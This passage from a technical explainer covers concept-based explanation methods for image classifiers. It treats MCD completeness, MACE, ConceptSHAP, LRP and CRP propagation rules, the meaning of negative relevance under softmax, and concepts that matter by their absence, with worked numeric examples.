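In the worked example, |w|² = 4 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 6.25 and |w^⊥|² = 0.25, so η = 0.96. The global relevance is 0.89 for concept 1 and 0.40 for concept 2. Concept 1 is therefore more important for the class, even though concept 2 contributed more to this image.

If the concepts are perpendicular, the squares of their global relevances add up to η. Vielhaben and colleagues write that the relevances themselves do, but here 0.89 and 0.40 add up to 1.29, whereas their squares, 0.80 and 0.16, add up to 0.96. If the concepts are not perpendicular, the squares generally do not add up to η either, because parts of the weight vector can overlap or cancel. The score itself does not have this problem because it depends only on the space that the concepts span together, not on how they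 divide it.

In most of their experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues used just enough concepts to reach η = 0.5. Half of the squared length of w then lies in directions that no concept covers, so w^⊥ is 71 per cent as long as w. The concepts still cover much more of w than would be expected by chance, since a random subspace with 210 of the 2,048 dimensions would cover about 10 per cent of the squared length on average.

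The complement's share of a logit depends on how much of the image's feature vectors lies in the uncovered directions as well as on η, so an η of 0.5 does not mean that the concepts explain half of every logit. The complement's share could be close to zero, or larger than the shares of all the concepts together. In the worked example, the complement has 4 per cent of the squared length of w, but its relevance of −0.5 is, in magnitude, 40 per cent of the total of 1.25. A careful user will therefore check the complement's relevance for each image as well as η.

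Kůr and colleagues propose a measure that does use images. They rebuild the feature vectors from the concepts alone and check how far the network's outputs move. In their tests on ResNet50, the outputs moved about a quarter as far as the worst case allowed when the concepts came from the pooled features, and about a tenth as far when they came from the last convolutional layer. This was partly because most of the missing content lay in directions that have little effect on the outputs. At the convolutional layer, errors at different positions also partly cancelled when averaged. A set of concepts can therefore miss much of the feature space while distorting the outputs much less than the worst case allows.

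Networks differ widely in how many concepts they need. With five concepts for the "beach wagon" class, Vielhaben and colleagues obtained an η of 0.89 for ResNet50, 0.84 for Swin-T (a Swin transformer) and 0.49 for ResNet50v2. The two ResNets have the same architecture, so the gap comes from training. Averaged over ten classes, η was lower for ResNet50v2 with 30 concepts than for ResNet50 with three. But ResNet50v2 was more accurate on these classes (84 per cent against 80), so a low η does not indicate a poor classifier. Vielhaben and colleagues interpret it as a sign that ResNet50v2's feature space has a richer structure.

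The comparison with Swin-T needs more care because its feature space has only 768 dimensions. A random 200-dimensional subspace would cover 26 per cent of the squared length in Swin-T, compared with 10 per cent in a ResNet50.

In 2025, Grobrügge and colleagues reported HU-MCD scores between 0.65 and 0.79 for the same ten classes on a ResNet50, with 11 to 20 clusters of segments per class. "Beach wagon" reached 0.73 with 19 clusters and "police van" 0.79 with 20. Adding a concept can only raise η or leave it unchanged, and HU-MCD used far more concepts than MCD's average of 4.8, so these figures don't show that segments give better coverage than grid positions.

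### Relevance from a trained approximation

MCD reads relevance directly from the network's own weights. Other methods train an additional model and measure each concept's contribution to that.

*MACE* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2020) attaches such a model to the last convolutional layer. For each class, the model learns ten concept maps, which are weighted combinations of channels with negative values set to zero. A small network turns each map into a list of 32 numbers that should be the same wherever the concept appears in the image. MACE multiplies this list by learned weights to get the concept's relevance, adds up the relevances for the class and applies a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until this value matches the original network's probability for the class.

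The resulting relevances can be positive or negative, and they can be used to explain classes that the network did not choose. For a photograph of a wolf, the network gave "fox" the second-highest probability, and only one of the fox concepts, the legs, had a positive relevance. Each relevance is a single number, though, and the accompanying concept maps show only activation.

MACE's relevances also add up, but to the output of the trained approximation before the sigmoid. This output estimates the log-odds of the class, ln(p / (1 − p)), and is not the network's logit. If the approximation is wrong for an image, the relevances don't show the error. Even if it matches the network's probability exactly, it may compute that probability differently. However, MACE works with networks such as VGG16, whose last convolutional layer does not satisfy MCD's condition.

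ConceptSHAP, a score introduced by Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, starts from accuracy. Yeh and colleagues reduce an image to its concept scores, which say how closely each part of the image matches each concept, with weak matches set to zero. They then train a small network with 500 hidden units to rebuild the layer's features from these scores, and pass the result through the rest of the original classifier. Their completeness score is

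(accuracy with rebuilt features − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.90 with its original features and 0.80 with the rebuilt ones, and chance is 0.02, the score is 0.78 / 0.88, or about 0.89. This score and MCD's are both called η, but they are not comparable. The score from Yeh and colleagues measures how well a trained network can recover correct answers from the concepts, while MCD's measures how much of a weight vector the concepts cover.

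ConceptSHAP divides completeness among the concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. A concept's value is the average gain in completeness from adding it, over all possible orders of adding the concepts. Suppose that concept 1 alone has a completeness of 0.5, concept 2 alone has 0.6, and both together have 0.8. Concept 1 adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its value is 0.35. Concept 2 gets 0.45, and the two values add up to 0.8. Each value describes a whole data set or a whole class, so ConceptSHAP cannot show where in an image a concept was relevant.

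This approach is useful when concepts interact. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model whose output depends on whether the number of concepts present is odd or even. Someone who knows about all but one of the concepts can only guess the output, so completeness stays at 0 until the last concept is added, then jumps to 1. No fixed contribution per concept could describe such a model. At a layer followed only by linear steps, concepts cannot interact this way, and each adds the same amount to the logit regardless of order. A concept's Shapley value for an image's logit is then its MCD relevance.

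Training a substitute for the final layer also helps little. Kůr and colleagues kept the concepts fixed and trained new final layers to predict the original outputs from them. The new layers reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent compared with rebuilding the features and applying the network's own final layer.

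## How is relevance traced for a concept in an earlier layer?

MCD's concept relevance map depends on a fixed weight for each channel, and only the last convolutional layer has such weights. Concepts in earlier layers affect the class logit through a ReLU. Suppose a neuron computes y = ReLU(x1 − x2) from two channels of an earlier layer, and y enters the logit with a weight of 1. A small increase in x1 raises the logit by the same amount when x1 is well above x2, but has no effect when x1 is well below x2. The effect of x1 on the class therefore depends on the other activations at that position, and no fixed vector w can describe it.

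Vielhaben and colleagues suggest a linear approximation for earlier layers, which would hold only close to the image under study. They point to LIME and Grad-CAM as examples to follow. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered versions of an input, and Grad-CAM derives channel weights from the gradient, the slope of the class score with respect to each activation. With a gradient g_xy in place of w, the relevance of concept l would be φ^l_xy · g_xy.

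For the small neuron with x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the slopes are 1 and −1, so the approximation assigns x1 a relevance of 3 and x2 a relevance of −1. But deleting x1 lowers y by only 2, from 2 to 0, because the ReLU cuts off negative values. Relevance can therefore differ from the effect of deletion in earlier layers, although the two are equal at the last layer.

### Dividing a score layer by layer

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) builds on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP first runs the image through the network and records every activation. It then divides the logit of the chosen class among the neurons of each lower layer in turn, down to the pixels. The amount a neuron receives is its relevance.

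Suppose neuron i has activation a_i and feeds neuron j in the next layer with weight w_ij. Its contribution to j is

z_ij = a_i w_ij,

and the contributions of all inputs add up to z_j. If j has relevance R_j, neuron i receives

R_i←j = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

For example, if two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to a neuron with relevance 12, they receive relevance 8 and 4. A neuron usually feeds many others, and its relevance R_i is the sum of what it receives from all of them. A ReLU passes relevance back unchanged. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, passes all the relevance back to that value.

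A neuron's bias contributes to z_j along with its inputs, so the inputs' shares z_ij / z_j add up to 1 only when the bias's share is included. With the biases' shares counted, no relevance is lost from one layer to the next. This property is called conservation, and it corresponds to completeness in MCD. The relevance of the pixels and of the biases in all layers adds up to the logit, but the relevance of the pixels alone generally does not.

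### Keeping one concept's share

An LRP map shows which pixels mattered for "dog" without separating the concepts that made them matter. Achtibat and colleagues separate them by interrupting the backward pass:

1. Pass the logit of the chosen class back to the layer that contains the concept.
2. Set the relevance of every channel in that layer to zero, except the concept's own.
3. Pass what remains down to the pixels.

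The concept's contribution to the logit is the sum, over all grid positions, of the relevance left after step 2. Each backward step is linear in the relevance, so the maps of all the channels in a layer add up to the ordinary LRP map. A user can also keep several channels, which adds their maps together. Applying masks in two layers keeps only the relevance that flows through the selected channels of both.

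Achtibat and colleagues applied CRP to a ResNet34 they had fine-tuned to recognise bird species. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the LRP map mainly highlighted the head. In an intermediate layer, they found separate channels for a red spot and black eyes on the head, for dots on the body, and for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The dotted texture contributed most to the prediction, which was not apparent from the LRP map.

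Summing the relevance in each concept's map is a better way to compare concepts than looking at the brightest points, which can be misleading. In one photograph of a dog, the LRP map strongly highlighted the eye, but the "fur" concept had more relevance in total. Its relevance was spread over many pixels, so each looked faint.

The same pass can show which channels in an earlier layer contribute to a concept. The user stops the pass one layer below the concept, before it reaches the pixels, and adds up the relevance in each channel there. In a VGG16, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues called "animal on branch" was relevant for a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird. Its relevance flowed back to channels for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and threads. This breakdown holds for one image and one class, and another photograph could activate the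 same concept channel through different channels in the layer below.

CRP selects channels, whereas an MCD concept is a subspace that may involve all of them. One way to combine the two is to insert a linear layer that splits each feature vector into its concept components, followed by another that sums them. The network's output stays the same, and the mask can go between the two layers.

### A strongly active concept with no relevance

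Achtibat and colleagues use a neuron with one positive and one negative weight, y = ReLU(x1 − x2), to show that a channel can activate strongly but receive no relevance. The input (5, 6) activates both channels strongly, but 5 − 6 is negative, so y is 0. A neuron with an output of 0 has no relevance to pass back, so both channels receive zero relevance through it.

The input (3, 1) activates both channels less, but y is now 2. The contributions are 3 and −1, so the shares are 3/2 and −1/2. If y has relevance 2, x1 receives 3 and x2 receives −1. The first input ranks above the second by activation for both channels, but below it by relevance for x1. This is one reason Achtibat and colleagues also choose prototypes by relevance.

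A channel with zero relevance can still affect the output, though. At (5, 6), x2 keeps the neuron switched off, and deleting it would raise y from 0 to 5. LRP divides up the score that the network produced, so it leaves out any contribution that another channel prevented.

### The link with MCD at the last layer

At the last convolutional layer, CRP and MCD arrive at the same formula. Let φ_k be the pooled activation of channel k and w_k its weight for the class. The contribution of the channel is φ_k w_k, and the total input of the class neuron, with the bias, is the logit itself. The basic LRP rule therefore gives channel k

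(φ_k w_k / logit) · logit = φ_k w_k.

CRP next passes relevance back through average pooling. If the grid has N positions, position (x, y) contributed φ_xy,k / N to the pooled value, so it receives a relevance of φ_xy,k w_k / N. When every channel is treated as its own concept, MCD gives φ_xy,k w_k, so the two maps differ only by the factor N. In the earlier example with four positions, concept 2 has a relevance of 4 at position C in MCD's map and 1 in CRP's.

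MCD then enlarges the grid by interpolation, while CRP continues propagating relevance through the lower layers to the pixels. The resulting maps can therefore look quite different even though they start from the same numbers.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) prove a more general result in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*. In networks built from linear, ReLU and max-pooling neurons, the basic LRP rule assigns each neuron a relevance equal to its activation times the gradient of the class score. That gradient is w_k / N at the last layer but varies with the position and the image in earlier layers. Under the basic rule, CRP is therefore also a local linear approximation, like the one Vielhaben and colleagues suggested, and the biases of later layers account for the rest of the logit.

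### Starting from the concept instead of the class

The backward pass can also begin in the middle of the network. The user sets the starting relevance of a channel to its own activation at each position, sets all other channels to zero, and passes the result down to the pixels. The map shows which pixels activated the concept. Because the pass does not include the layers above, the map does not show whether the network used the concept, or for which class. It is a concept activation map at pixel resolution, although it looks like a relevance map and comes from the same software.

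Below the concept's layer, the passes for activation maps and relevance maps differ only in their starting values. For a single channel at the last convolutional layer, the activation map starts from φ_xy,k and the relevance map from φ_xy,k w_k / N. The two pixel maps therefore have the same pattern, with the colours reversed if w_k is negative. In earlier layers, the patterns can differ. For example, a position with the input (5, 6) would be prominent in the activation map but could be blank in the relevance map.

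Achtibat and colleagues use maps that start from activation to make prototypes easier to understand. They crop each example image to the receptive field of the most active neuron, compute the map and black out the areas where it falls below 40 per cent of its maximum. One prototype was a bird with a striking red spot on its head, which drew their attention, but the map showed that the channel was responding to stripes on the bird's breast. The method also works for neurons in fully connected layers, which have no spatial grid to enlarge.

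The 2026 genomics study *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* uses such maps to find out which motifs (short DNA patterns that regulatory proteins recognise) a unit detects. People cannot read these maps by eye as they would a photograph, so each unit needs further analysis, and the study first uses statistical tests to choose which units to analyse. It uses separate scores for a unit's strongest activation, which reflects what the unit detects, and its CRP relevance for each cell type, which also reflects how the rest of the network uses the unit.

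*This looks more like that* (Gautam, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) compares a backward pass of this kind with an enlarged activation map in ProtoPNet. This classifier compares each patch of an image with a set of learned prototypes and computes its class scores from the similarities. The standard ProtoPNet explanation enlarges a prototype's grid of similarities to the size of the image. Prototypical Relevance Propagation, the method the paper introduces, instead starts from the prototype's similarity score and uses LRP to trace it back to the pixels.

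One example is a photograph of a horse on grass with a photographer's watermark in the lower left corner. For one "horse" prototype, the enlarged map highlighted that corner but was too coarse to show whether the grass or the watermark was responsible. The backward pass assigned high relevance to the watermark. On a second photograph, the enlarged map spread over much of the image, while the backward pass again highlighted the watermark.

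A pass that starts from the similarity score shows only that the text made the image resemble the prototype. Gautam and colleagues' conclusion that the network used the text to predict "horse" also depends on the weight that connects the prototype to "horse" in the output layer.

### How much the propagation rules matter

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For the input (5, 4.9), y is 0.1, and the shares are 50 and −49. If y has a relevance of 0.1, the two channels receive 5 and −4.9. For the nearly identical input (5, 5.1), both receive nothing. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call division by small values the main drawback of current methods. Their rule avoids such division but conserves relevance only up to a constant factor.

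Other rules divide a neuron's relevance differently. The table shows the results of four of them for the input (3, 1), where y has a relevance of 2.

| Rule | Division of relevance | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | In proportion to the signed contributions | 3 | −1 |
| z+ | Among positive contributions only | 2 | 0 |
| αβ, with α = 2 and β = −1 | Twice the relevance to positive contributions, minus once the relevance to negative ones | 4 | −2 |
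| Flat | Equally among all inputs | 1 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2, so conservation cannot be used to tell which rule is right. Depending on the rule, x2 counts for the class, against it or not at all.

Achtibat and colleagues follow a common recommendation and mix rules. They use the ε-rule in fully connected layers, the flat rule in the first convolutional layer, and the z+ rule in the other convolutional layers. The ε-rule is the basic rule with a small constant added to the denominator to prevent extreme shares. Used alone in deep networks, it tends to produce noisy maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes such mixtures as empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule.

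The mixture also affects the signs, because neither z+ nor the flat rule turns positive relevance into negative. In a VGG16, negative values in a CRP map can therefore only originate in the fully connected layers. If one channel suppresses another within the convolutional layers, as x2 suppresses y, the map does not show the suppression as negative evidence.

Under some rules, relevance depends on how a network is written, even when the output is the same. For positive inputs, a network can compute x1 + x2 directly, or it can compute h1 = x1 + 2·x2 and h2 = x2 and then subtract h2 from h1. For the input (1, 1), the z+ rule gives channels x1 and x2 a relevance of 1 each in the first version, but 2/3 and 4/3 in the second. The basic rule gives 1 and 1 in both. Achtibat and colleagues therefore first rewrite a network in a standard form, for instance by merging batch normalisation, which rescales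 activations, into a neighbouring layer.

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri measured how much the choice of rule changes LRP maps of a VGG16. They used the same rule throughout the network, except at max pooling, and tested most properties on 200 photographs. To measure faithfulness, they blurred patches of the image from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order, and compared the effects on the network's output. Higher scores are better, and a random map scored about zero. On 50 more photographs, they also compared the maps for the network's top two predicted classes, using a correlation that equals 1 when both maps rank the pixels identically by strength of relevance, ignoring signs.

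| Rule | Negative share of pixel relevance | Share of logit left with biases | Faithfulness | Correlation between two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 92% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| z+ | 0% | 16% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| αβ (2, −1), adjusted to conserve relevance | 20% | 32% | 0.431 | 1.00 |

The basic rule, which matches MCD at the last layer, did little better than chance at the pixels. It was also the least stable, as imperceptible noise changed its maps by 1.5 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent or less for z+ and αβ. But the more faithful rules produced maps that hardly depended on the class, which is a serious weakness. These results are for maps of whole predictions, and CRP's mixture handles the fully connected layers differently, so the figures do not carry over directly to concept maps. They do suggest computing a concept's map for a second class as a check. If the two maps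 look the same, they show where the concept is but not what it does for either class, and only the concept's total relevance can distinguish the classes.

The ranking of the rules also depends on the network, so a rule that works well on VGG16 may be a poor choice for a more recent one. ConvNeXt-Tiny, for example, is a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative. On this network, z+ lost 45 per cent of the logit in a typical image because some neurons had no inputs with positive contributions to receive the relevance. After Gibaru and Nyiri fixed this, z+ and the basic rule had the same faithfulness, 0.216. The αβ rule inflated the relevances until their absolute values added up to 21 times the logit.

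Broader findings may depend less on the choice of propagation rule. Gibaru and Nyiri also reversed CRP's question by asking which channels carry the evidence from a given region of the image. In 200 photographs of cats and dogs, they compared z+ with a rule that also assigns non-negative relevance to negative contributions. The animal's head accounted for 42 per cent of the logit under both rules. Half of that evidence passed through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer under z+, and through 31 under the other rule. Neither rule produces negative relevance in this setting, so the comparison cannot show whether the sign of the relevance depends on the rule.

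## What does a negative relevance value mean?

A negative value on a concept relevance map means that the concept is present at that location and lowers the chosen class's logit. Without the concept's component of the feature vector, the logit would be higher.

A concept with several dimensions can support a class in one direction and oppose it in another, as concept 1 did at positions A and B of the four-position example. An activation map gives only the component's length, so it cannot show whether the concept supports or opposes the class, whatever its scale or colours.

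If the last convolutional layer ends in a ReLU, the sign of a single channel's relevance depends only on its weight for the class, so it is the same at every position and in every image. Only a concept that has more than one dimension, or one that can take negative values, can have both signs on one map.

### Four filters that respond to buttons

Achtibat and colleagues give an example of similar activation maps with different relevance maps. They grouped the filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 by how similarly they activated over a set of images. One group responded to typewriter and laptop keys, remote control buttons, dials, and roof shingles photographed at an angle. Someone looking only at activations might treat the whole group as one "button" concept.

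They then examined four of these filters on a photograph of a remote control and one of a laptop, computing relevance for each photograph's own class.

| Filter | Typical pattern | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard layouts | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | Weakly negative or none |

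In the picture of the remote control, all four filters were active along the same diagonal through the middle, but the network used them differently. It treated round buttons as evidence for a remote control and keyboard keys as evidence against one. Filter 446 was also active but hardly mattered for either class, though it was highly relevant for a third, "typewriter keyboard".

These are only two photographs, and the relevance values in a VGG-16 depend on the propagation rule. Deleting filter 357 and checking whether the "remote control" score rises would test the sign of its relevance more directly.

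### Zero is not fixed by the softmax

There is a more general difficulty with signs, which also affects networks where the relevances add up exactly. The softmax function computes the probability of class k as

y_k = exp(logit_k) / Σ_j exp(logit_j).

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Adding one vector u to the weight vector of every class therefore changes every logit by φ · u but leaves the probabilities unchanged. The relevance of concept l at each position, however, changes by φ^l_xy · u, which can differ between positions.

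In the four-position example, the class weights were (2, −1, 1, −0.5). Adding (0, 3, 0, 0) to the weights of every class changes these to (2, 2, 1, −0.5). The relevance of concept 1 at position B goes from −3 to 6, and its pooled relevance from 0.75 to 4.5. All logits rise by 3.75, so the predictions stay the same. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions for every photograph even when a concept's relevance to a class is negative in one and positive in the other.

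*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) describes this problem for maps based on the gradient of a logit. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) shows it for class activation maps, where changing the final weights can brighten a region or make it vanish. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) proves that adding any map to the class activation maps leaves the probabilities unchanged, as long as every class gets the same one.

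For a single photograph, changing the weights can produce any such map. If the photograph's 49 ResNet50 feature vectors are linearly independent, then for any choice of 49 values there is a vector u for which φ_xy · u takes those values. The same u would also change the maps of other photographs.

A relevance of −3 doesn't show whether the concept makes the class less probable, because that also depends on how the concept affects the other logits. But it does correctly describe how this network arrives at this logit, so Srinivas and Fleuret go a little too far in concluding that individual logits are "meaningless on their own".

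### Comparing one class with another

The simplest remedy is to subtract the map of a rival class. For classes a and b, the difference is

φ^l_xy · (w_a − w_b),

and any vector added to both sets of weights cancels. A positive value means that the concept favours a over b. The second class in the four-position example had weights (−1, 2, 1, 0.5). The table compares the two classes before and after adding (0, 3, 0, 0) to both.

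| Concept and position | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 1, shifted | Class 2, shifted | Difference, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 at A | 6 | −3 | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Concept 1 at B | −3 | 6 | 6 | 15 | −9 |
| Concept 1 at C | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Concept 2 at C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Complement at D | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −4 |

Concept 1 at B favours class 2 by 9 in both versions, even though its relevance for class 1 is positive after the shift. Concept 2 had the largest pooled relevance for class 1, but it has no effect on which of the two classes the model chooses.

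Visser, Roberts and Hammer (*Contrastive Concept Importance*, 2026) used NMF to extract ten concepts for "beagle" from a ResNet50. They then measured how much each concept contributed to the difference between the logits for "beagle" and "English foxhound", two similar hounds. Because only a linear layer follows, this contribution is the amount of the concept times the dot product of its direction with w_a − w_b, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. One concept that was important for "beagle" in general mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart. Another had a strongly negative value, so it favoured the foxhound, although a reader who saw only its importance ranking for "beagle" might take it as evidence for a beagle.

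Several concepts raised both logits, so they largely cancelled in the difference. They seem to represent features that all hounds or dogs share. When Visser and colleagues compared the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network confused with the beagle less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

As a test, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts for each of 202 pairs of classes. This moved the difference between the logits further in the expected direction than removing random concepts did. The advantage over a ranking by general importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. The researchers advise against relying on the exact sizes of the values, since NMF does not reproduce the features perfectly.

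With a thousand classes, a concept's relevance depends on which other classes the target class is compared with. One version of Setpal and Liu's method subtracts the average map of all classes. The genomics study *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* centres its CRP scores across cell types in the same way. But ImageNet includes many vehicles and tools, so a concept such as fur would distinguish a golden retriever from the average class without helping to distinguish it from a Labrador.

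*DiffGradCAM* (2025) offers three baselines, namely the mean of the rival logits, their maximum, and a smooth version of the maximum that gives the strongest rivals the most weight. Another option is to explain the probability instead of the logit, which *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) found to be a simple way to get maps that contrast classes. The reason is visible in the gradient of the probability with respect to the pooled features,

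y_k (w_k − Σ_j y_j w_j).

This subtracts the probability-weighted average of the class weights. Adding the same vector to every class's weights doesn't change the result, because the probabilities sum to 1.

It is less clear whether the freedom to shift maps causes trouble in practice. Some training methods, such as GALS and EBL, steer a class's map away from the background so that the network relies on the object. A network could in principle satisfy them by shifting all classes' maps together, without changing any prediction. Setpal and Liu instead penalise differences between maps, so a shared shift does not lower the penalty. They suspect that such shifts explain why earlier methods did not help on ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, where standard training had an accuracy of 74.8 per cent, GALS 73.8, EBL 74.8 and their own method 75.8.

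Two of their other results suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. On a finer 14 by 14 grid, both GALS and EBL did better than standard training on the same task. On a task with two classes of birds, their method reached 73.3 per cent on unfamiliar backgrounds, against 54.5 for GALS and 51.3 for EBL. In their analysis, this task does not have the loophole, because a single logit passed through a sigmoid already measures one class against the other.

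### How training settles the sign

The softmax loss cannot distinguish a network from its shifted versions. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that there is therefore no training pressure for such shifts to have any systematic relationship to the image. But developers usually add weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and this penalty does distinguish them. For K classes whose weight vectors have the mean w̄,

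Σ_k |w_k + u|² = Σ_k |w_k|² + 2K u · w̄ + K |u|².

The sum is smallest when u = −w̄, so among all versions of a network with the same probabilities, weight decay favours the one whose class weights average to zero. If the two classes in the example were the only ones, their mean weight vector would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Subtracting it would give the favoured weights, (1.5, −1.5, 0, −0.5) and (−1.5, 1.5, 0, 0.5), and reduce the sum of squares from 12.5 to 9.5.

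Training also keeps the mean of the class weight vectors close to zero. For one image, the gradient of the softmax loss with respect to w_k is (y_k − t_k) φ, where t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities y_k and the targets t_k both sum to 1 over the classes, so the gradients sum to zero. Ordinary gradient descent on the loss therefore never moves the mean weight vector, while weight decay shrinks it at every step. The mean also starts small, because the average of 1,000 independent random vectors is about 3 per cent as long as a typical one.

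In a softmax network trained this way, the relevance maps should already be close to centred, and a negative value means that the concept contributes less to this class than to the average class. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, do not preserve the exact cancellation across classes. Any offset is easy to detect by averaging the class weight vectors, and to correct by subtracting that average from each vector.

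If the loss uses a separate sigmoid for each class, each probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−logit_k)) and depends on only one logit. Adding 3.75 to every logit would then make every class more probable and change the loss. A negative relevance therefore lowers the probability of its class regardless of the other classes' logits.

Vielhaben and colleagues report that ResNet50v2 was trained with a multilabel loss, which treats each class as a yes-or-no question. The negative contribution of the orthogonal complement in the police van photograph therefore does not come from the softmax. Explaining why the network preferred one class to another would still require subtracting one class's map from the other's, because a concept can support both classes.

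Oh and Noh add such a loss to already trained classifiers, keeping the original final layers for the prediction and training a copy with sigmoid outputs for the maps. To test the maps, they multiplied each photograph by its map and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell. With class activation maps, the average drop went from 44.2 to 13.9 per cent on a ResNet50 for bird species, a large improvement, but rose from 31.5 to 43.6 per cent on a VGG-16 for car models. The new maps describe the copy, not the layers that made the prediction. Oh and Noh also set negative channel weights to zero before drawing the maps, so their results do not show whether the negative signs are right.

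### Negative values from overlapping concepts

Even with the class weights settled, a negative relevance can come from the way MCD splits a feature vector. In the earlier example of two concepts 30 degrees apart, if the class weights are (1, 1), the feature vector (0, 1) has relevances of −1.73 for A and 2.73 for B, which sum to 1.

A's direction, (1, 0), supports the class, even though A appears on the map to be strong evidence against it. A's relevance is negative because the split uses a negative amount of A to cancel the excess from B. At an angle of 10 degrees, the relevances of A and B would be −5.67 and 6.67, which still total 1.

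To check whether a negative value reflects genuine opposition, the user can take the dot product of the component with the whole feature vector. At position B of the four-position example, the component is the whole feature vector and the product is 9, so the opposition is genuine. At position A, the product is 0, which suggests that the component mainly cancels another. The user can then add the relevance maps of the overlapping concepts and interpret the sum, which does not depend on how the split divides their shared content. Subtracting a rival class's map would not remove that dependence, because it changes the class weights but not the split.

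NMF avoids the problem by not allowing negative amounts of a concept. Fitted to the same feature vector, it gives relevances of 0 for A and 0.68 for B, and the remaining 0.32 comes from the part of the vector that the fit leaves unexplained. With NMF, a negative relevance can only mean that the concept's direction opposes the class.

### What is lost when negative values are cut off

Many methods show only the positive part of a map. Grad-CAM, for example, ends with a ReLU, which keeps only what raises the chosen logit (*On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, 2026). This is reasonable for finding the object in a picture, but less so for explaining a decision.

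Setting negative values to zero changes the class activation map in the four-position example from 6, −3, 4 and −2 to 6, 0, 4 and 0. Its mean rises from 1.25 to 2.5, so it no longer matches the logit. Positions B and D look irrelevant, although both lower the score. In the button-filter example, the same change would leave the map for "remote control" blank for both filter 357, which opposes the class, and filter 446, which has no relevance for it.

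The cut also makes the choice of zero matter more. Position B is blank before the shift by (0, 3, 0, 0), but afterward it has a value of 6 and is as bright as position A. On a signed map, a user can at least see how far a value is from zero and compare it with the others.

Removing negative values with a ReLU hides more in a class map than in separate concept maps. If one concept contributes 4 at some position and another contributes −3, the class map has a value of 1 there, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. The map doesn't show that two larger contributions nearly cancelled. Separate concept maps would show the 4 even after a ReLU, but would show the −3 only without one.

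### Concepts that matter by being absent

A network can also use the absence of a concept. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image would lower the neuron's activation. For this, the neuron must have a negative weight from whatever detects the concept, as well as another source of activation, such as a bias or a second concept. For example, an Irish setter's snout might activate a neuron for that breed, and another breed's snout might suppress it.

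Neither kind of map can show, for a photograph of a setter, that another breed's snout would have lowered the class score. That snout is not in the photograph, so its component is zero, and so are its activation and relevance. The activation map does correctly show that the concept is absent.

Hesse and colleagues solve this by computing the map for a class on images of other classes, where the missing concept does appear. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. On an image without one, the map for the answer "no green pixel" highlighted only the red and blue pixels. On an image with a green pixel, the map for the same answer was negative at that pixel.

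At the last convolutional layer, part of this information is available without any image. If the dot product of a concept's direction with the class weights is negative, adding the concept would lower the class's logit. For a concept with several dimensions, the effect on the logit depends on the form in which the concept appears, so example images are still necessary.

A concept can also include the absence of a feature. If a channel responds to a setter's snout only when no spaniel's snout is nearby, its prototypes all show setters, and its map doesn't show the second condition. Hesse and colleagues therefore also look for the image patches that activate a channel least. To test whether these patches suppress the channel, they pasted a 48 by 48 pixel patch into a corner of each of the 100 images that activated it most. The table gives the average activation in the final layer before the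 classification head.

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches removed more than two thirds of the activation in VGG19 and more than four fifths in ResNet-50, while random patches removed about a tenth. This is good evidence of suppression, and it does not depend on the softmax because the experiment measures hidden channels directly. In the examples that Hesse and colleagues inspected, the suppressing patterns often came from closely related classes. For instance, Border Collie features activated one channel important for that class, while features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppressed it.

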